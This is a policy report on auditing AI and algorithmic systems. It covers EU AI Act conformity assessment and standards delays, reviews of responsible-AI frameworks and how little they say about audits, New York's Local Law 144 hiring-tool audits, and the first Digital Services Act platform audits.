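Any provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An auditor can tell whether such a change happened only if the provider recorded its changes. A vendor that retrains its tool every month without keeping the old versions could call each change minor, and nobody could disprove it.

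Self-assessment is cheaper, and there may not be enough notified bodies to examine every high-risk system. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other stand-alone systems, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether the notified bodies have the capacity. It would need some outside checks of self-assessed systems to judge how well self-assessment has worked.

### Late standards and later deadlines

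As of December 2026, the hiring vendor does not yet have to meet any of these duties. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products.

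One reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards. If a system conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards should also provide the detail that the Act omits, such as what a log needs to contain.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for harmonised standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to the first standard, EN 18286, in the EU's Official Journal, as the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider runs its procedures. The others were still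 in development that month. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice instead.

If the delays continue, the Commission can write common specifications itself, which would have a similar legal effect. Providers of biometric systems do not yet have a complete set of standards to apply, so they could not choose self-assessment if the rules applied today.

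The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The people who write the standards will largely decide what counts as a sufficient log or a representative dataset, and applicants have as much at stake in those decisions as vendors do.

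### What the records cost

Storage is the smallest cost. If the hiring tool scores a million applications a year and each log entry takes two kilobytes, the log grows by two gigabytes a year, less space than the photos on many phones take up. Keeping the CVs, at 200 kilobytes each, adds 200 gigabytes a year.

Privacy is the larger concern, because an archive of a million CVs is worth stealing and keeping CVs longer exposes more people. One compromise is to delete each CV after six months but keep its fingerprint with the log entry. A rejected applicant who still has the original file could give it to an auditor, who could confirm that it matches the fingerprint and run it through the system again. The employer could also keep monthly totals of women and men who passed. An auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from these totals, but could no longer check them against individual records.

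Checks for ethnic bias create a sharper conflict. Ethnicity, religion and health, but not sex, are among the "special categories" of data that European law protects most strictly. The Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data when this was strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems under the same conditions. A company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not give other parties access to them. An outside auditor who arrives a year later may therefore find a signed report about ethnic bias but no data to check it against. The auditor could partly avoid this problem by specifying the test in advance and watching the company run it.

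Staff time is probably the main expense for a small vendor. The amended Act lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. This reduces the writing, but the vendor still has to test the tool, examine its data and build the log.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time. The European Union's amending law instead attributes the heavier-than-expected burden to late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. If Raposo is right, the remedy is to require less, whereas on the EU's account vendors mainly need to know what is enough to comply.

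The EU's explanation is more convincing for logs. A programmer needs very little time to record a version number and a score if the log is part of the original design. Paying lawyers to guess which events an authority will consider relevant, or rebuilding a finished product when they guess wrong, costs far more. A standard with an example log entry for hiring tools would save a five-person company much of that expense, and auditors could use the same software to read the logs of every vendor that followed the standard.

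## Why do responsible-AI frameworks seldom say how systems are to be audited?

The EU's AI Act lists the records that a hiring vendor must keep, but most documents on responsible AI call for far less. Governments, companies and non-profit groups have developed more than 80 AI ethics frameworks since 2016, according to Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*. Earlier reviews that they cite, including one by Fjeld and colleagues (2020), found that accountability was among the most common values in such frameworks.

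An organisation can endorse accountability in one sentence, but anyone auditing its hiring tool needs to know which records to request, who may request them, what result counts as a failure and what happens after one. None of the reviews discussed below counted how many frameworks specify these details, but several made closely related counts.

### What the reviews counted

Ayling and Chapman (2022), in *Putting AI ethics to work*, collected 169 documents on AI ethics published between 2016 and 2020 and kept the 39 that offered a practical way to apply ethical principles. They classed 16 of these as audit tools, for examining a system that is already running, and another 16 as impact assessments. Thirty-five of the 39 were for self-assessment, which a company can do without involving anyone else, and five had some external element (one apparently had both). Those five included public registers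 and a database of incidents, which are not audits. Only the standards of the IEEE, an engineers' association, required outside verification.

Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2023) examined 148 resources in *A Rapid Review of Responsible AI Frameworks* to see which phases of software development each one covered, from setting requirements to deployment. They report that more than half (96 out of 174) cover only the first phase. But 174 is more than the number of resources or of the organisations that proposed them, so it probably counts phases and not frameworks. If so, the requirements phase accounts for 55 per cent of all the coverage, which is a weaker result than the one they report. It is clearer that fewer than 6 per cent of the frameworks covered all five phases and that more than 80 per cent came without a tool.

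In their rapid review, Barletta and colleagues left out the principle of responsibility because documents rarely define it clearly, so the review offers little evidence about accountability. They also had to drop some company frameworks from the count of phases because the companies have audit methods but sell the audits as a service and keep the details secret.

A later review, *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), covered the practical tools that these two had found to be scarce. It started with 1,313 papers and identified 226 tools with concrete instructions. Only 82 came with any evidence that they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Of those 82, 78 per cent addressed the work of developers, 18 per cent the work of an organisation's leaders and 10 per cent the communities affected.

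These figures don't show how many tools serve auditors, because Kuehnert and colleagues grouped auditors with testers and system integrators and excluded tools meant for governments. They did find one clear counterexample, the Government Accountability Office's set of questions and procedures for auditors. The office audits the American government for Congress, and its tool was one of only two validated tools that covered every stage of a system's life.

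*A Systematic Mapping Study on Responsible AI Risk Assessment* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks that organisations were already using, more than half of them from governments. Even among these, only half described the procedure at all, and just one, a Dutch government assessment of fundamental rights, specified who takes part in each step. None stated what data, tools or money each step requires. Although these frameworks are for risk assessments rather than audits, an auditor would need the same information.

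The newest count partly contradicts the premise that frameworks seldom say how systems are to be audited. Papademas and colleagues analysed the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which had 938 entries in July 2025. Twenty-four were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for systems that meet certain requirements. The marks concentrated on validating a finished system and monitoring it in use, and few covered its design. Papademas and colleagues criticise this as an "audit culture". An organisation has to check something before it awards a certificate, but they relied on the OECD's labels and did not examine how precisely each mark describes its audit.

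The claim that frameworks seldom say how to audit systems is therefore too broad. Most documents that set out principles stop there. There are many practical tools, but they mostly help a company examine itself, and instructions for an outside auditor are rare. Several of the exceptions come from organisations that audit or certify, so people who have to carry out an audit can evidently specify one. Besides the American agency and the IEEE, these organisations include public audit institutions, whose checklist, mentioned by Verma and colleagues, lists the documents an auditor needs at different stages of a system's life. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own framework because it too had to carry out audits.

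### Two frameworks that do mention auditing

The best-known principles are not silent on the subject. In 2019 the EU's expert group on trustworthy AI made auditability part of its accountability requirement. The OECD asks organisations to ensure traceability so that others can analyse a system's outputs and get answers to their enquiries. It mentions auditing only in its explanation of the principle, which is not part of the principle itself. An auditor of the hiring tool would still have questions about both texts:

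| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" (EU expert group) | How the auditor gets to see them, and what criteria to assess them against |
| "especially in critical applications" (EU expert group) | Whether hiring is one |
| Traceability "appropriate to the context" (OECD) | Whether the employer keeps its log for a month or for two years |
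| "consistent with the state of the art" (OECD) | Whether to compare the vendor with the best in its industry or with the average |
| "conducting or allowing auditing where justified" (OECD) | Who can insist on an audit if the vendor considers it unjustified |

The wording still has some use. A regulator could cite the expert group's text to argue that a vendor ought to keep records, and the vendor could hardly deny that auditing is relevant to accountability. But if the vendor kept its log for only a month and called that appropriate to the context, the regulator could not use the OECD's principle to prove the vendor wrong.

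### What auditors find missing

Auditors describe the same gap from their side. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools that auditors use or could use, from software to guidebooks. They also interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, among them journalists, academics, government staff and employees of technology companies. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit:

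| Stage | Tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 | Statements of principle, checklists, model cards |
| Analysing performance | 116 | Software that measures fairness or accuracy |
| Discovering harms | 43 | Incident databases, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Collecting data independently | 42 | Automated browsing, data donated by users |
| Advocacy after the audit | 13 | Networks of campaigners, legal search |
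| Access provided by the developer | 12 | Controlled interfaces to a model or its data |
| Communicating the results | 2 | Software for visualising datasets |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support more than one stage. The first two stages together have 300 entries, compared with 58 for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy combined.

Of the 184 tools for setting standards, 75 are statements of principle or similar documents, 41 are checklists and other self-assessments, and only 8 per cent include any code or data. Several interviewees found the available standards too vague to use. One, from a civil society group, was nervous about how readily lawmakers were adopting the language of audits and asked, "What are we auditing for?" Another wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness. An interviewee at a technology company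 suggested that regulators divide their guidance into what a company must, should and could do.

Lack of access to data was among auditors' most frequent complaints. A civil society auditor said companies usually gave access only to people willing to speak well of the technology. Even auditors who had the data struggled to use it. One government auditor estimated that 90 per cent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns contained and whether it made sense to join them. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for this task. A framework could save auditors much of this work by requiring developers to describe their records in a common format.

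A journalist among the interviewees thought that inside access was the wrong thing to ask for and could be "a trap", because the company controls what the auditor sees, while the system's outputs are what affect people. A framework that provides access only through the developer may therefore leave outside auditors worse off than a rule that protects independent testing.

The interviewees said the least about what happens after an audit. One argued that people who design audits should put as much work into the penalties, but Ojewale and colleagues describe tools for this stage as mostly an aspiration. They cite an earlier survey of audit practitioners in which more than 65 per cent said the auditee had not committed to fixing problems within a set time.

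Ojewale and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, mostly in North America, and searched for tools almost entirely in English. They stopped adding tools in September 2023. A wider search would surely change the percentages, but it would have to find a very large number of tools for communicating results to close a gap of 184 to 2.

### Wording that everyone can sign

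None of these researchers asked the people who draft frameworks why they write so little about audits. Their explanations are therefore mostly inferences from the documents or from auditors' experience.

One explanation is that general wording is easier to agree on. The OECD notes that accountability, responsibility and liability "carry different meanings across cultures and languages". Governments that disagree about whether inspectors should be allowed to enter a software company can all support auditing "where justified".

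Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group that drafted one set of guidelines, called them "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague", as Papademas and colleagues report. His account is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but he was an unhappy member, and his complaint concerned difficult subjects such as explainability, not auditing in particular.

The need for agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because a company that writes its own principles needs nobody else's agreement. In the sample of Barletta and colleagues, 43 per cent of companies' documents contained only abstract principles, compared with 60 per cent of those from public bodies, non-profit groups and other communities. Documents that need wider agreement do seem to be more abstract, but something else must explain the companies' abstract documents. Perhaps companies prefer promises that nobody can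 show they have broken. Barletta and colleagues raise the possibility that some companies exaggerate their ethical efforts, but they have no evidence about anyone's motives.

### Tools written for engineers

The evidence about who the tools are for is more direct, because researchers could count the intended users. In addition to the 78 per cent figure in the review by Kuehnert and colleagues, the OECD's catalogue shows that trust marks are aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom at policymakers. A study of AI ethics toolkits, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that most focus on technical work with models and give everyone else a vague role such as "raising concerns", although their makers claim that fairness is also a social matter.

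This explains why so few tools contain instructions for an auditor. An engineer at the hiring vendor can use a fairness library to calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio in minutes, but the library's developers have no reason to cover how long the vendor must keep the result or who may see it.

But developers also build the logs, so a document for developers is the natural place to list the events that a system should record. Developers write model cards and auditors read them, so one document can serve both groups. Writing for developers therefore explains the missing audit procedures much better than the missing record-keeping rules. The 78 per cent is also partly due to the search, because a review that excluded tools for governments was bound to find fewer tools for inspectors.

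### Measures that nobody has agreed on

People drafting these frameworks have few models for specifying an accountability audit, because even the OECD's and NIST's catalogues of metrics had nothing on the subject in 2023. Auditors also lack a common method. In a survey of 152 respondents cited by Ojewale and colleagues, 62 per cent used existing tools, but only 7 per cent followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

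The existing tools fit this explanation. In the OECD's catalogue, Papademas and colleagues found many tools for transparency, fairness and robustness but few for explainability, security or environmental sustainability. They suggest that engineers concentrate on what they can quantify. Similarly, some of the auditors Ojewale and colleagues interviewed found that assessment templates focused too narrowly on fairness, which has more formulas than any other principle.

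The omission of audit requirements could also be a cause of the lack of agreed measures. Researchers develop measures when somebody needs them, and a framework that doesn't require results creates no demand. Much of an audit doesn't depend on measures at all. Rules that the employer keeps the log for two years, or that the auditor rather than the vendor selects the sample, are precise under every definition of fairness. A lack of agreed measures is a good reason to leave out thresholds, but it does not explain why frameworks omit rules like these.

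### Secrets, costs and lawsuits

Verma and colleagues describe a conflict between principles. Openness and fairness are reasons for disclosure, while security and intellectual property are reasons against it, and developers and auditors have to work out the balance themselves. Privacy makes this harder, because the hiring tool's log is full of personal data. A drafting group that cannot resolve such a conflict might well leave it out of the framework.

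The documented cases of conflict between trade secrecy and auditing involve companies, not the people who draft frameworks. Verma and colleagues report that some organisations deliberately obscure who is responsible for a system and cite trade secrets to keep outside auditors away. This shows how the conflict obstructs audits, but not that it shaped the text of any framework. Frameworks could also address the conflict in a sentence, by recommending confidentiality agreements and secure rooms.

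Cost is harder to assess as a reason. Documentation takes up developers' time, so a company or trade association that writes a framework has a reason not to demand much of it. However, public bodies and non-profit groups also write general frameworks, and they would not have to pay for a vendor's record-keeping. None of the 16 frameworks in the mapping study by Xia and colleagues covers costs. Their writers might have avoided an awkward subject, or they might equally never have worked through the procedure in enough detail to estimate its cost.

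Records can also become evidence in court. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a test report showing that the vendor knew in March that the tool disadvantaged women and released it in April anyway. A civil society auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that organisations frequently ask what liability an audit could create, and that some hire an outsider for that reason.

Outside auditors face legal risks of their own. In the United States they fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which may make it a crime to break a website's terms of service. One journalist called the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool "insane". In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. The company at first implied that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required this, but backtracked when the Commission called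 the claim inaccurate.

All of this is good evidence that legal exposure discourages audits. It could plausibly also discourage drafters from specifying audits at a company whose lawyers review its principles before publication, but this is much less plausible at a university or a charity. If anything, a charity has the opposite interest, because its own researchers would benefit from a framework with a rule that companies should not sue people who test their systems in good faith.

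### Waiting for laws and standards

Drafters of voluntary principles may expect someone else to specify how to audit systems. In older fields, the law usually supplied such details. Ayling and Chapman point out that financial audits follow accounting rules that most countries have adopted into law, and that American law has required environmental impact statements since about 1970. No such law applied to the AI tools they reviewed, so a company could choose a tool, use it and keep the result to itself.

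The wording of the principles fits this explanation. The OECD refers to "applicable regulatory frameworks" and to the state of the art, both of which others are supposed to define. EU legislators in turn left many of the AI Act's details to standards bodies. The Commission did not publish the reference to the first harmonised standard until October 2026, more than seven years after the expert group had given auditability a key role.

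The people who might write audit standards are also waiting for others to act. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that audits are entering the law while the industry still lacks "shared understandings and expectations of audit goals and procedures". In January 2025, Nandi still listed procedural standards among the things that had to be developed. Several auditors interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues wanted regulators to define good practice. If those drafting frameworks look to the law, legislators to standards bodies, and auditors to regulators, each group has a defensible reason to leave the specification to someone else.

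This delegation is explicit in the EU, where the Act itself provides for standards. For the voluntary frameworks it is an inference, and it fits some of them badly. Many come from countries or organisations that had no AI law in prospect when they published, so these frameworks could not have been written to leave room for one.

### The case for staying general

Some drafters may have thought it wise to leave out the details. Xia and colleagues criticise most of the frameworks they studied, but accept that high-level ones have to be abstract so that they apply widely and are "less prone to obsolescence". For example, a hospital, a bank and a hiring vendor can all follow the same general principle of traceability, but they can't all use the same log format.

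Technical requirements go out of date. Verma and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay kept learning from the people who talked to it, some of whom were malicious, and within 24 hours it was posting racist messages. A framework that required auditors to inspect the training data before release would have been sensible for most systems of that period, but it would have been little help with Tay, which learned to be offensive after its release.

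Detailed rules can also lead to box-ticking. Papademas and colleagues worry that companies will treat audits as a last-minute formality if nobody considers ethics during the design. An interviewee in Ojewale and colleagues' study said that a template or checklist was "not the right answer", but also thought that many organisations did not know where to start and that a tool with a built-in framework would help them.

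The objection that audit rules go out of date is strong against rules that specify methods, but much weaker against rules that specify results. A rule that the vendor must store the weight its model gives to each item on a CV would make little sense once an AI agent does the shortlisting. A rule that an outside auditor must be able to recalculate last year's pass rates for women and men would still make sense, whatever technology the vendor uses. Rules about who may demand an audit and who receives the report would also still apply to new models. Drafters can put these lasting rules in the main text and the technical details in an annex that a named body has to review every year or two.

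Keeping frameworks general has not prevented box-ticking. Thirteen of the 16 frameworks in the mapping study already use questionnaires or checklists, and the answers depend largely on the judgement of whoever fills them in. Vague questions are the easiest to tick. A vendor that keeps no logs can answer "yes" to "Is the system auditable?", but it would have to lie to say that it can produce the log within ten days.

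Xia and colleagues offer a more useful test of a framework than its length or detail. They consider an abstract framework acceptable if it is backed by concrete techniques, either named or easy to infer, and if managers understand the assessment's inputs and outputs and the people and resources it needs. The OECD's accountability principle partly meets the first condition, since the OECD's own catalogue has hundreds of tools. But the principle doesn't specify which tool the hiring vendor should choose or when it has done enough. A one-page supplement for a single use, such as hiring, could specify both and leave the principle as general as its signatories need.

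## What happened where the law made audits compulsory?

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools, and its rules specify how to calculate bias. The European Union requires much broader audits. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and is separate from the AI Act, the largest platforms must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with nearly all their duties. Some of those duties concern recommender systems, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees.

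### What New York requires of employers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that these employers and agencies may not use such a tool without a bias audit from the past year. The vendor that built the tool usually holds the model and the training data but has no duties under the law.

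The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the hiring tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and the CV and a written test 30 per cent each. If the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35, the law no longer applies, though applicants still face the same tool with the same faults.

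The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. The combinations would expose a tool that mainly disadvantages Black women. If the tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. An employer that interviews only the top 10 per cent might have equal shares of women and men above the median but interview almost no women.

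The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. DCWP allowed this because small numbers can distort a ratio, but a small share of a large total can still be a fair number of people. With 5,000 applicants, the published audit could omit a group of 90 even if only 9 of them (10 per cent) passed while everyone else passed at 30 per cent. A two-proportion test on those figures gives a *z* of about 4.1, so chance is not a credible explanation for the gap.

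The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, notes that the employer has to offer one only if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their tools' impact ratios, however high or low, but sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 complies if it publishes the figure. The penalty for breaking the law is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

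### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, spending at most 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and the organisation Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

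| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell graduates, so the sample provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers drew it from a list that also included employers from their pilot study of published audits, which would tend to raise the count.

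It would be easy to conclude that 95 per cent of these employers broke the law, but the researchers do not. They give seven possible reasons for finding nothing, and several of them are innocent:

| Why a search might find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
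| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it | Yes |
| It sends its notices to candidates by email or post | No, but the audit must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Perhaps, since they should be conspicuous |

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

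The employers' replies suggest some reasons for the silence. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is legal. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that other employers had also given up the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, which the law does not require employers to measure.

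Publication was still uncommon a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

### Why the published ratios look so good

The 18 audits in *Null Compliance* included only 13 different reports, because some employers that used the same vendor posted the same report. The reports contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.80. If these reports were typical, hiring tools would seldom put any group at a serious disadvantage.

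The posted audits are probably not typical. In a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, people who work in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups. They could not establish why, and they admit that their data cannot prove that employers hide bad results.

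Employers with bad results do have an incentive not to publish them. One violation that lasts all year costs at most $1,500 × 365, or $547,500, although the text doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job or per applicant, and counting each applicant separately would make the fines much larger. A published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit that costs the employer far more than $547,500, so a lawyer might advise the employer to risk the fine. The Justice Department's 2026 objection to the four-fifths rule has made federal action less likely, but private plaintiffs can still sue.

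The published reports also have gaps. Employers used the 2 per cent rule to leave out 20 per cent of the ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. One report, on the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios for race or ethnicity.

### The audit of the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement had been "ineffective" over the law's first two years, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

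DCWP had mostly waited for complaints. To complain, a rejected applicant has to realise that software was involved, know that the law exists and notice that the employer has not published an audit. Even then, the complaint might not reach DCWP, as happened with 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's 311 helpline.

DCWP had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several problems, and some might turn out to be harmless, so 17 companies did not necessarily break the law. But DCWP's staff had not used their own "Enforcement Workbook" or asked the city's technology office for help, so they probably missed most of the problems.

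DCWP accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask to see the tools working. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become its commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert, reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws. In *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city council ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

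More staff should help DCWP find mistakes in published audits. Finding employers that wrongly decided the law did not apply to them is much harder, because they have published nothing to review. DCWP would have to ask employers how they weigh a tool's score, and it could sensibly start with the promised interviews and demonstrations.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA's audit rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates each one, so a platform cannot exempt itself.

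The auditor checks each duty in turn and must reach "a reasonable level of assurance" (*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024), a term from financial auditing for high but not absolute confidence. The auditor's opinion on each duty is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but should improve something, and "negative" if it did not comply. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if any one of these conclusions is negative.

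The platform pays for the audit, but the law limits its choice of auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also needs proven technical expertise. The platform must cooperate and give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms, a right that few outside auditors have.

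If an audit opinion is not positive, the report must include recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out (text quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, 2023). The platform then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. It can refuse a recommendation but must give its reasons and describe any other steps it has taken. Platforms publish these reports alongside the audits, with confidential passages removed, so outsiders can compare the auditor's advice with the company's response. Google (2025), for example, published an implementation report covering June 2024 to May 2025.

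New York has no equivalent. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has no duty to explain it or to change anything.

### Two rounds of results

Platforms published their first audits at the end of 2024 and their second a year later. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19, as Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The results for the main social media platforms were as follows. (Systemic risks are dangers that a platform poses to society, for example to elections, fundamental rights or public health.)

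| Platform | Auditor | Main duties on systemic risk, 2024 | Overall opinion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | No conclusion | None given |
| TikTok | KPMG | No conclusion | Negative |
| X | FTI Consulting in 2024, BDO in 2025 | Negative on two duties | Negative |
| YouTube and Pinterest | EY | Positive, some with comments | Negative |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Positive, some with comments | Negative |
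| Snapchat | EY | Positive, some with comments | Positive with comments |

The overall audit opinions were more negative than the conclusions on individual duties. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services, of which 19 got a negative overall opinion in 2025. That year, 79 per cent of the conclusions on individual duties were positive, up from 72 per cent in 2024, and 6 per cent were negative, down from 11 per cent.

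KPMG has an interest in showing that the system works, and these figures have flaws. The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so a platform's record can improve because its auditor stopped judging the difficult parts. The ranking of platforms is also unreliable at the top and bottom. Wikipedia had the most negative conclusions in 2025, and the adult site Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive opinion. But their auditors gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG then applied it to every duty within that article. A single failure at Wikipedia could therefore count several times.

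The results for particular duties are more informative:

| Duty, 2025 round | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Take measures to reduce them | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the main factors behind recommendations | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
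| Offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors found the most failures on the first duty, sending notices, which is specific enough to check by taking a sample of decisions and counting how many notices went out on time and explained how to appeal. The duties on systemic risks, such as dangers to democracy, are far vaguer, and there auditors tended to add a comment instead of failing the platform. They may have found fewer failures because it is hard to fail a platform on a duty with no agreed standard, rather than because platforms manage those risks better.

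The results for recommender systems seem to have improved most. Between 13 and 25 per cent of conclusions on these duties were negative in 2024, and none were in 2025. But many platforms still did not explain how much weight each factor carries, which users would need to know to understand why one video keeps appearing and another never does.

### How deep the auditors looked

Daniel Holznagel, a legal scholar who read most of the first round of audits, was unimpressed. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), he reports that EY copied the text of the law as its criteria for auditing Facebook, sometimes adding "Management's definition", Facebook's own reading of a term. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

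For example, platforms must handle users' complaints in a timely manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Facebook met it, but not whether 72 hours is quick enough. Facebook has then set the threshold for its own audit, like the employer that writes its own fairness policy. Holznagel still sees some value in the reports because they make these definitions public. Nobody outside Facebook knew the figure before the audit, but now a regulator or campaign group can argue that 72 hours is too long.

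An auditor that accepts the platform's reading can also miss a failure. Campaign groups complained that people who chose a feed without profiling on Facebook or Instagram could not make that choice permanent. EY did not mention this as a problem. Its criterion did not require the choice to last, so an option that reset itself could still pass. This is a good reason to doubt the clean results for recommender systems in 2025.

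Holznagel also found that auditors did little testing. EY reported that it inspected a submission through Facebook's system for reporting illegal content and confirmed that a receipt arrived. An auditor could instead send several hundred reports of different kinds and measure how Facebook responded. He notes that testers did roughly that under an earlier German law on social media.

The reports were weakest on algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY stated that it was giving no assurance about how the platform's algorithms were designed, run or monitored. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn included similar statements. EY did compare YouTube's code and documents with its public explanation of what drives recommendations. That check could show whether the explanation was accurate, but not whether the recommendations push teenagers towards harmful videos.

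Other researchers found similar problems elsewhere in the reports. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors assessed eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare advertising. The auditors found all eight compliant, although they had interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. KPMG itself observes that in 2025 many reports did not consistently explain how the auditor tested each duty, so readers often cannot tell a strong "positive" from a weak one.

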